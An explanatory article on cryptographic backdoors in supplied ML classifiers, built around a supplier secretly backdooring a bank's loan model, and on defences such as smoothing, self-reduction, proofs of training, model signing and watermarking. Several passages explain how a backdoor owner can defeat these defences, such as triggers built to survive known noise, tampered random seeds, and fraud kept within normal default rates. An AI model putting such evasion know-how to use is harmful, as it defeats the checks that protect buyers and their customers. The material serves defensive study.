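The bank can also leave the model as it is and change how it asks questions. For each application it makes many copies, adds a little random noise to every number in each copy, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. This is called randomised smoothing. If *h* is the model Snoogle delivered, the averaged model is

*h̃*(*x*) = average of *h*(*x* + *t*),

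where *t* is bell-curve noise with standard deviation *σ* in each number. (Here *h̃* is the bank's protected version, not a backdoored model.) The bank chooses *σ*, the noise radius.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this for models that return a score between −1 and 1. Their Theorem 2.4, which they state precisely as Theorem 7.1, has two parts:

- For any two inputs *x* and *y*, |*h̃*(*x*) − *h̃*(*y*)| ≤ (*e*√2/*σ*)·‖*x* − *y*‖.
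- The average error of *h̃* is at most the average error of *h* plus 2*Lσ*√*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs and *L* limits how fast the true score can change as the input changes.

The first part holds no matter what Snoogle has built. Since *e*√2 is about 3.84, a small change to an application can only change its averaged score a little. The second part gives the loss in accuracy and assumes the inputs are spread evenly over some region. The bank doesn't need that assumption, because it can measure the averaged model's accuracy on its own labelled applications.

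A larger radius *σ* gives more protection but lowers accuracy. With 100 inputs, *L* = 0.001 and *σ* = 5, a change of length 0.25 can move the score by at most 0.19, and the averaging adds at most 0.1 to the error. Doubling *σ* halves the limit on the score change and doubles the limit on the added error.

The guarantee is much weaker against a signature than this example suggests. Writing an Ed25519 signature and the desired answer into a string of bits can change 513 of them, which moves the input by up to √513, or about 22.6. To keep the effect on the score below 0.25, the bank would need a *σ* of about 350, although the inputs are only 0 or 1. Noise that large would obscure the application's contents. The published proof of the bound drops a term, but the bound is still true, and a standard calculation lowers its constant from 3.84 to about 0.8, which would still require a *σ* of about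 72.

In practice, far less noise should be enough, because a signature fails if a single bit is wrong. If the bank flips each bit with a probability of 1%, all 512 bits of the signature stay unchanged in only about one copy in 170, and the backdoor also needs the message to be unchanged in that copy. Almost every copy therefore gets the ordinary classifier's answer, so the average is close to that answer.

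Each decision requires many runs of the model. By the paper's formula, estimating the averaged score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 106,000. The number of runs doesn't grow with the size of the input. This may be acceptable for a small loan classifier, but it would require a very large amount of computation for a large model.

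### When the owner knows the radius

An owner who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a trigger that survives it. As a simple example, suppose the bank rounds an image's colour values instead of adding noise, and Snoogle hides a signature in the lowest binary digit of each of 512 values.

The bank can erase the signature by rounding every colour value down to an even number, so that 151 becomes 150. This sets the lowest binary digit of every value to 0. No value changes by more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the classifier should be about as accurate as before.

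If Snoogle expects the rounding, it can use the second-lowest digit instead, and sign the picture as it will look after rounding. The bank can then clear two digits, and Snoogle can move to the third:

| Lowest digits the bank clears | Most that any value changes through rounding | Change that survives the rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 |

Snoogle has the advantage because it has to alter at most 513 of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, while the bank has to coarsen all of them. The bank is likely to lose accuracy before Snoogle's changes become obvious.

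The same problem arises with random noise. Error-correcting codes can make a trigger withstand noise that is small compared with the trigger itself, though they somewhat weaken non-replicability. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, the bank would need so much noise that the model would become useless on clean inputs. The bank therefore has good reason to keep its radius secret.

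*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to defeat averaging. In its example, the US tax authority buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud, and the supplier wants certain people's returns to pass. The supplier can build a model that gives the wrong answer for a favoured person's return and for every return close to it, so averaging over those returns still gives a wrong answer. The region is a tiny part of all possible returns, so the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. The averaged model still gives similar answers to similar returns, as the theorem guarantees, but in this region the answers are all wrong.

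### Asking about other inputs instead

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proposes a method that can remove a backdoor without determining whether one exists. The method doesn't depend on the neighbourhood of the suspicious input. The paper compares it to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

The idea comes from 1980s work on faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 45 safely, a user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. The user then asks for 87 + 85, which is 72 modulo 100. The random number cancels out, so 72 is also the answer to 27 + 45.

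The three calls are all correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 27 + 45 wrong when asked directly. This technique, called random self-reduction, replaces a question the program may get wrong with random questions it mostly gets right.

A loan model allows something similar if the true score follows a simple rule. Take three times the applicant's income minus the loan, with approval for any score above zero. A customer who earns 40,000 applies for 130,000, and Snoogle has added a trigger to her application. The bank doesn't show it to the model. Instead, it picks two other applications on a straight line with hers:

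| Application | Income | Loan | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers | 40,000 | 130,000 | Not asked |
| First helper | 50,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Second helper | 60,000 | 110,000 | 70,000 |

The score rises by 40,000 at each step along the line, so her score must be 30,000 − 40,000 = −10,000, and the bank refuses the loan. The trigger has no effect because the model never receives it as input.

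Each helper, taken by itself, must look like a random draw from all possible applications. Snoogle then can't have prepared wrong answers for most of the helpers without making the model inaccurate overall, which the bank's accuracy test would reveal. A few helpers may still get wrong answers, so the bank repeats the process with new lines and takes the median.

### What the guarantee covers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count a defence as successful if its answers are essentially the same as those of a clean model that the defender would be happy to use, however the attacker designed the suspicious model. For linear rules with *n* input variables, the theorem requires the suspicious model to be within *δ*/(20*n*) of the true score on all but a small fraction of inputs. The protected answer is then within *δ* of the linear rule for every input, including any the attacker chooses, except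 with negligible probability. The bank needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions it has to ask doesn't depend on *n*, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take a number of examples that grows with *n*.

Because of the factor of 20*n*, the model must be much more accurate than the scores the bank wants. For scores accurate to within 1,000, a bank with five inputs needs a model accurate to within 10, and a bank with 1,000 inputs needs one accurate to within 0.05. Errors grow because random points in many dimensions tend to be far from any particular point and at similar distances from it. If the two helpers are at distances 0.98 and 0.99 from the customer's application, an error of 0.001 in each score can become an error of about 0.2 when the bank extends the line.

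The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin *δ*. A second version of the method removes this bias by estimating it from labelled examples and subtracting it, provided the noise in the true labels isn't malicious. It also reduces the growth in the error from order *n* to order *n*^0.9, a fairly small improvement.

The method extends to polynomial rules, which can include squares and products of inputs. For a polynomial of degree *k*, the bank needs *k* + 1 helpers on each line. With the constants in the proof, the error can grow by a factor of 4(80*nk*²)^*k*. For 100 inputs and degree 2, this is about 4 billion, so the model would have to be almost perfect. The researchers show that such rapid growth is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

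A different technique applies to models that take bits as input and output yes or no. Any such rule can be written as a weighted sum of parities, which record whether the number of 1s in some group of inputs is odd or even. A rule is Fourier-heavy if every parity it uses has a weight of at least a threshold *τ*. Rules that depend on only a few inputs are Fourier-heavy, and so are shallow decision trees. The bank queries the model to find which parities have large weights, then discards the model and re-estimates those weights from its own labelled examples.

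Snoogle has almost no influence on the result. If the model is accurate enough, each weight is within *τ*/3 of the true one. With *τ* = 0.3, every parity in the true rule has a weight of at least 0.2 in the model, and every other parity has at most 0.1. A cutoff between these values gives the same list whatever else Snoogle has done to the model, so the bank ends up with a complete new classifier that contains nothing of Snoogle's.

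The untrusted model is still useful because finding the right parities from random examples alone can be very slow. Researchers conjecture that no method can do this efficiently for some of the rules this technique covers. But for yes-or-no answers, the model's error rate must be at most (*τ*/12)², which for *τ* = 0.3 is about 6 mistakes in 10,000.

### What the bank has to assume

The bank can check the model's accuracy with a small sample of labelled applications, but it generally has to assume that the true rule is close to linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy. This assumption is about the world, not the model, so Snoogle can't make it false by building a cleverer backdoor. It may still be false, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

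The theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over all possible values. Data from real applicants doesn't fit this assumption, since incomes and loan amounts tend to rise together. Photographs are much further from it, because randomly chosen pixel values look like static, and there is no reason to expect an image classifier to be accurate on static.

No method of this kind can work for every rule. If the true answers follow no pattern, the answer for one application can't be inferred from the answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that questioning the model then takes about as much work as collecting new labelled examples. They add that Christiano and three co-authors use cryptographic assumptions, including obfuscation, to prove a similar result for defenders who can read the weights.

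They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice, and leave open whether it would also work for broader families of rules, which are common in real data. A signature check poses no special difficulty for these methods, because they use only the model's answers and do not depend on how the backdoor works.

### Proving how the model was trained

The last defence applies before delivery. Cryptographic proofs let one party show that it carried out a long calculation correctly, and checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. If Snoogle and the bank agree on a training algorithm and data, Snoogle could prove that it produced the delivered weights by running that algorithm on that data. A trainer who cheated would almost certainly fail the check.

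To see what such a proof would rule out, it helps to know how a backdoor can get into a model. Kaneko lists the routes by which information about a trigger can reach it. The table adds what would close each route:

| Route | What would close it |
|---|---|
| Labels of the training examples | Data the bank trusts, and a proof that training used it |
| Training inputs chosen to suit the trigger | The same |
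| Weights written directly | A proof that the agreed algorithm produced the weights |
| Random numbers used in training | Random numbers that the trainer couldn't choose |
| A secret supplied when the model runs, or an outside program | Control over the inputs and the system around the model |

A proof of training would exclude a signature check that Snoogle adds to a finished classifier, which uses the third route. It wouldn't exclude the fourth. Training usually starts from random weights, and in the backdoor for random Fourier features, the owner tampers only with those. It then runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and can truthfully prove that it did. Inspecting the random numbers wouldn't help the bank, because this backdoor is white-box undetectable.

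This gap matters less for non-replicable backdoors than for others. The three constructions described earlier that hide a backdoor in random weights are all replicable, because a customer can copy the key from a triggered input. Proof of training with an unchecked seed (the starting value for the random numbers) would therefore stop the known signature-based backdoors but not these three.

Goldwasser and colleagues name three ways to close the gap:

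- The bank supplies the random numbers as part of the input to training. This protects the bank, but not its customers if the bank itself is dishonest, since whoever chooses the numbers could plant the backdoor.
- Snoogle proves that it sampled the numbers correctly. One way might be to agree on a public generator that stretches a short seed into all the numbers needed. Snoogle would then have to find a seed that happened to produce weights with the secret structure, and with a good generator it would have practically no chance of doing so.
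- Several servers generate the numbers together, using a protocol that works as long as at least one of them is honest.

In a two-party version of the third method, Snoogle picks a random string, say 1011, and sends the bank a commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents Snoogle from changing it later. The bank then announces its own string, 0110. Snoogle reveals its string, and they combine the two by writing 1 wherever the strings differ and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. If either party chose at random, the result is random. Without the commitment, whoever announced their string last could choose the result.

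In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that producing a proof takes considerably more work than the training it describes, though they hoped the technology would mature. A bank that outsources training because it lacks computing power has to pay for both the training and the proof.

They consider it a more serious limitation that a proof is useful only to a bank that knows which algorithm it wants. If the bank hired Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle chooses the procedure. It could then present a valid proof that it had followed that procedure, even if the last step was to add a signature check.

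## What does it change for trust in models supplied by others?

Buyers who can't get a proof of training have to rely on weaker evidence from testing the model, searching it for triggers, and checking who released it. A backdoor that only its owner can use makes some of this evidence less informative. It also changes a dishonest supplier's potential gains and risks.

### What a failed search shows

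According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025), methods for reconstructing a trigger or inspecting a model generally assume a fixed pattern and will probably have trouble with triggers that change with the input. Signatures change in this way, although the passage doesn't discuss them.

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 2% chance that its classifier has an ordinary fixed trigger and a 1% chance that it has a signature check (both figures are invented). It searches for a trigger and finds nothing. If the search is as good as Bullwinkel and colleagues' search of language models, which found a working trigger in 41 of 47 backdoored models, the chance of a fixed trigger falls from 2% to about 0.3%. The chance of a signature check barely changes, from 1% to 1.02%, because the search cannot detect one.

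### What the owner gains and risks

Bogdanov and colleagues mention that a trainer could sell access to its hidden control, and Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a profile-cleaning service. Neither paper works out when selling such access would be profitable, so the rest of this argument is inference.

A fixed trigger is dangerous for the supplier as well as for the banks that use the model. If someone who bought the trigger posts it online, anyone can attack every one of those banks, and the banks will soon look for the cause. This risk alone might deter a supplier from planting a backdoor. With a signature check, a customer can leak only the inputs they bought, so the deterrent is much weaker.

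Exclusive use also lets the owner keep the fraud rare. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans a year and 2% of borrowers default, so it has 200 defaults, normally varying by about 14 from year to year. If Snoogle sells ten approvals to people who never repay, the bank sees about 210 defaults, which is within the normal range. A public trigger might bring in hundreds of fraudulent borrowers.

However, any customer could provide evidence of the backdoor. A bank that suspects Snoogle could have an investigator pose as a customer and buy a cleaned application, which may be easier than finding the backdoor in the weights. To rule out a natural adversarial example, the investigator could then change one unimportant digit at a time. If the signature covers the whole application, each change turns the approval back into a refusal, whereas a natural adversarial example would probably still be approved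 after most of these changes. The test is less conclusive if the owner has used an error-correcting code to make the trigger tolerate small changes.

### What a signed model file establishes

Some suppliers now sign the files in which they distribute models. This has nothing to do with a signature check inside a backdoored model, although both use the same cryptographic tool. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a standard for it, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works as follows:

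1. The supplier computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with its private key.
3. The buyer checks the signature with the supplier's public key, recomputes the hashes from the files it received, and compares them with the list.

If everything matches, the buyer knows that the model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has changed it since. OpenSSF recommends signing during training and checking the signature every time someone uploads the model, deploys it or builds another model from it.

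Checking the file's signature would reveal that an intruder had replaced Snoogle's verification key in the bank's copy. But if Snoogle planted the backdoor before signing the file, the check still passes, because the bank has the file that Snoogle released. File signing can therefore protect a dishonest supplier's exclusive access by keeping rivals from taking over its backdoor unnoticed. This is also an inference, but it follows directly from how file signing works.

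A supplier can sign statements about a model as well as the model itself. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts such statements into claims about integrity, provenance and other properties. The table applies them to Snoogle:

| Type of claim | What Snoogle signs | How the backdoor could still be there |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model has this hash | Snoogle added the backdoor before computing the hash |
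| Provenance | We trained the model with this procedure on this data | Snoogle left a step out of its description |
| Property | The model scored 95% on this test | The score is correct, but the test contained no triggered inputs |

With a signed provenance claim, the bank has to trust the supplier, whereas a cryptographic proof of training would let the bank check the calculation. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Its approach relies on reputation, since buyers can stop trusting a signer whose claim they discover to be false, but this works badly for a backdoor they may never discover.

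### Tracing a trigger to its maker

If the bank finds a valid signature in an old application, whoever made the signature almost certainly had the signing key. A fixed trigger gives no such evidence, because anyone who has seen it can use it. The papers on these backdoors don't develop this into a method of attribution, but it follows from the unforgeability of the signatures. It applies only to triggered inputs that aren't copies of earlier ones, since anyone who has a triggered input can resubmit it.

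The verification key is just a number, so it doesn't identify Snoogle. A company that adapted the model for the bank could have added the check, and so could an intruder on the website that hosted it. If the check is in a file that Snoogle signed, either Snoogle released the model with the check in it or someone else controlled its release process. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model when training ends and again on publication, because an insider could alter it in between. Comparing the two versions could show when the check was added.

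Snoogle could still claim that somebody stole its signing key. It could even publish the key anonymously after it finished selling approvals, so that anyone could have made an undated trigger. To guard against this, the bank needs reliable records of when it received each application. A signature it received before the key became public must have come from someone who already had the key.

### Official guidance

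NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) is the New Zealand release of joint guidance on AI supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised the guidance in March with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency.

NCSC-NZ lists backdoors among the risks of using other people's models. It recommends using reputable suppliers but warns that this doesn't remove all the risk. It also recommends checking hashes and signatures. It notes in its section on data that such checks don't cover changes made before publication, and its section on models refers readers to that advice.

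NCSC-NZ doesn't discuss signature-based triggers, but some of its recommendations would make them harder to use. For example, it recommends file formats that contain only weights, because other formats can carry malicious code. Such a format would also exclude a separate verification program like the one in Ngo and colleagues' image backdoor, as long as the bank supplies the code that runs the network.

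Another recommendation is to compare several models trained for the same task. Suppose the bank buys classifiers from three unrelated suppliers and follows the majority. Snoogle's trigger changes only its own classifier's vote, so if the other two would refuse the loan, the bank still refuses it. The majority vote protects the bank even if it never notices the attack. If each classifier is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the three disagree on about 14% of applications, so one more disagreement wouldn't stand out. The bank has to pay for three classifiers, and the protection fails if the suppliers all started from the same backdoored model.

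NCSC-NZ also suggests reproducible builds, where the supplier releases the components and instructions so buyers can build the model themselves and compare the result. This would reveal a signature check that Snoogle added without mentioning it in the instructions. For a large model, though, the buyer would have to repeat the training it had paid someone else to do.

None of this amounts to a general solution. NIST calls the design of models that resist poisoning by suppliers a "critical open problem".

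### Using the same property to prove ownership

A trainer can also use a hidden mechanism to show that a model is theirs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* credits one of the first two such schemes to *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi et al., 2018). In these schemes, the owner trains the model to give wrong labels to a secret set of images, called a trigger set. Another model that gives the same wrong labels is probably a copy.

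The owner has to fix the trigger set in advance, because otherwise it is easy to make a false claim of ownership. For example, someone could run 100 images of random noise through another person's ten-class image classifier, record the labels it assigns, and present the images and labels as his own trigger set. The classifier would reproduce all 100 labels when tested.

Requiring a false claimant to calculate the labels from a secret key doesn't stop him if he can still choose the images. Each calculated label has about a one in ten chance of matching the classifier's answer, so he can try about 1,000 images and keep the 100 or so that match. He would fail if he had to deposit the images and labels with a third party before the owner released the model.

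A signature check provides stronger evidence of ownership, because a valid signature must change the model's answer. Someone who falsely claims the model can't produce a signature that the owner's verification key accepts. They could add their own check to a stolen copy, but their signatures wouldn't work on the original.

#### Watermarks, access control and leak tracing

Ngo and colleagues built a watermark of this kind. They took 100 pictures of handwritten digits and used a keyed hash to assign each one a label from the classifier's classes. An auditor receives the pictures, the labels and a signature for each picture. If a picture is submitted with a valid signature, the system returns the assigned label. Otherwise it returns the classifier's usual answer.

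They used a similar design for two other purposes. For access control, the system gives correct answers only to users with a valid key. To trace leaks, the owner gives each user a separate copy of the model, with its own key and its own labels for the 100 pictures. If a copy turns up somewhere else, those labels show whose copy it was. They tested this with 100 simulated users. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 classifiers in each test:

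| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark, valid signatures | 100% | 100% |
| Watermark, no valid signatures | 14% | 0% |
| Access control, valid key | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Access control, invalid key | 9.91% | 0.09% |
| Leak tracing, the user's own labels | 100% | 100% |
| Leak tracing, another user's labels, average | 10.04% | 0.10% |
| Leak tracing, another user's labels, highest | 23% | 2% |

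The low figures are close to what random guessing would give, which is 10% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The 23% is also consistent with chance, because a hundred users form 4,950 pairs, and the best accidental match among them should be about 22 or 23 labels out of 100.

These tests don't include a thief who tampers with the system. Ngo and colleagues imagine someone stealing the model with malware or an insider's help and then offering it as a rival service. Because the verifier is a separate block, retraining the classifier wouldn't remove the watermark, but a thief who has the files can leave the verifier out. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes work only if other people have no more than query access. The watermark also doesn't survive distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers.

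The access control has another weakness. Users send their signing key to the system with each batch of images, and the system signs for them, so anyone who runs a fake version of the service could collect the keys. Users would be safer if they signed their requests themselves and kept their keys private.

Non-replicability could make the watermark more useful than it was in this experiment. During an audit, the suspected thief sees the pictures with their signatures and could later present them as his own proof of ownership, but he can't sign a new picture. If a judge chose a new picture for each audit and asked the claimant to sign it, records of earlier audits wouldn't help him.

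#### A proof built into the first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues don't need a separate verifier. In their construction, the trainer builds a random first layer around a secret list *z* of +1s and −1s, so that adding *z* to an input hardly changes the output. Their Theorem 1 uses *z* as a proof of ownership, π. A public procedure *V* feeds the model two inputs, *z* and a list of zeros, and accepts the proof if the outputs are close enough. If the network meets their conditions, the theorem guarantees the following:

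- A model trained with the proof differs from an ordinary one by at most about √(*m*/*n*) in total variation distance, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the number of outputs of the first layer.
- *V* always accepts the real proof.
- No efficient attacker who has the full model but not *z* can produce a proof that *V* accepts, except with negligible probability.

Because *V* needs only two queries, a judge could test a model that a suspected thief runs on his own servers.

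The owner can use this proof only once because it reveals *z*, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a version with zero-knowledge proofs. To see how such a proof can work, suppose you have a red ball and a green ball and want to convince a colour-blind friend that they are different. Your friend puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, she is convinced that the balls differ, but she hasn't learned which one is red.

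In the same way, the owner would convince a judge that they know a list *z* that passes the test without revealing *z*. Even someone who had collected many earlier proofs couldn't produce a new one. This guarantee is much like non-replicability. Bogdanov and colleagues haven't built this version but expect it to be efficient because the judge's test is so simple. Someone might still reuse an old proof, so each proof should depend on a fresh challenge from the judge.

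Theorem 1 covers forged proofs but not attempts to remove the real one, which may be easy. Take a first layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, whose weights have a standard deviation of 1. If a thief adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight, *z* moves the layer's output by about

0.01 × √(100 × 10) ≈ 0.3.

That is about ten times as far as the best result Bogdanov and colleagues got by searching without the key on a network of this size. After the thief's change, *z* would do worse than a list that anyone could find, and *V* would have to reject it. The noise might hardly affect the model's accuracy. This is a rough calculation, and the paper doesn't report testing such an attack.

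### How far the theory applies in practice

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on a model from a trainer they can't trust has to allow for a hidden backdoor. They also write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but this is broader than what their theorems show. Their result covers any classifier if the buyer can only query the model, but only particular networks with one hidden layer of random weights if the buyer can read the weights.

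Bogdanov and colleagues point out this restriction. They also object that the later constructions based on obfuscation are far from practical and require honest suppliers to deliver obfuscated models too. They consider their own conditions more natural. Random projections are a standard way to reduce the number of values in each input while roughly preserving the distances between inputs. To make networks more robust, some researchers already limit how much each layer can stretch its inputs, and computers already store images as whole numbers.

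Their result also covers deep networks. For an input of a million numbers, one of their examples has a first layer with 1,000 outputs and about 32 layers in total. Even with the least favourable settings the example allows, the formula gives a backdoor strength of around 2²⁸⁰, ignoring constant factors. (The strength compares how close the owner can bring two outputs with how close anyone else can.)

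That figure depends on storing the weights with far more precision than real networks use. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding errors would probably limit the key's advantage over a random list to a factor of tens of millions. The best known efficient search without the key should achieve a factor of about 30, so the owner would be ahead by a factor of about a million at the first layer. But with a common setting for the units in the later layers, the guaranteed advantage can shrink by a factor of 100 at each layer, so in the worst case three layers would eliminate it. These are rough estimates, and the backdoor may work better than the guarantee suggests, but it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain in a deep network used in practice.

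Whether Goldwasser and colleagues' warning applies to a particular buyer depends mainly on how that buyer gets the model:

| What the buyer receives | How an owner could plant a backdoor | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the supplier's servers | Run a signature checker next to the model | Ngo and colleagues built one for images, but theirs lets people copy a trigger to other images |
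| Weights and the supplier's own code | Include the checker in the code | The same program would work, but a buyer who reads the code could find it |
| Weights only, with a layout the supplier chose | Encode the checker in the weights | Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible but didn't test it, and an inspector could probably see it |
| Weights only, with a layout and training procedure the buyer chose | Tamper with the random starting weights | The known methods need special networks, and anyone who sees a triggered input can copy the trigger |

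These backdoors are most practical in hosted models, where the supplier doesn't need obfuscation or an unusual network because the buyer never sees what runs on the server. The supplier could also change individual answers by hand, without a backdoor. A signature check would mainly let it sell approvals without knowing when each customer will apply, and without customers being able to make their own.

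The objection is stronger when a buyer receives only the weights and controls everything else. A backdoor that only its owner can trigger would then need a check that runs inside the network's weights, and nobody has shown such a check working.

A buyer also can't learn from the theorems how likely a supplier is to do any of this. In NIST's real-world examples of poisoning, outsiders fed bad examples to a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware detection service, all of which kept learning after release. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over training, but a dishonest supplier already has that control. NCSC-NZ reports that people continue to upload model files containing malicious code to popular sharing sites, where security checks fail to flag them. For someone who only wants to harm whoever downloads a model, this is much easier than building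 a signature check.
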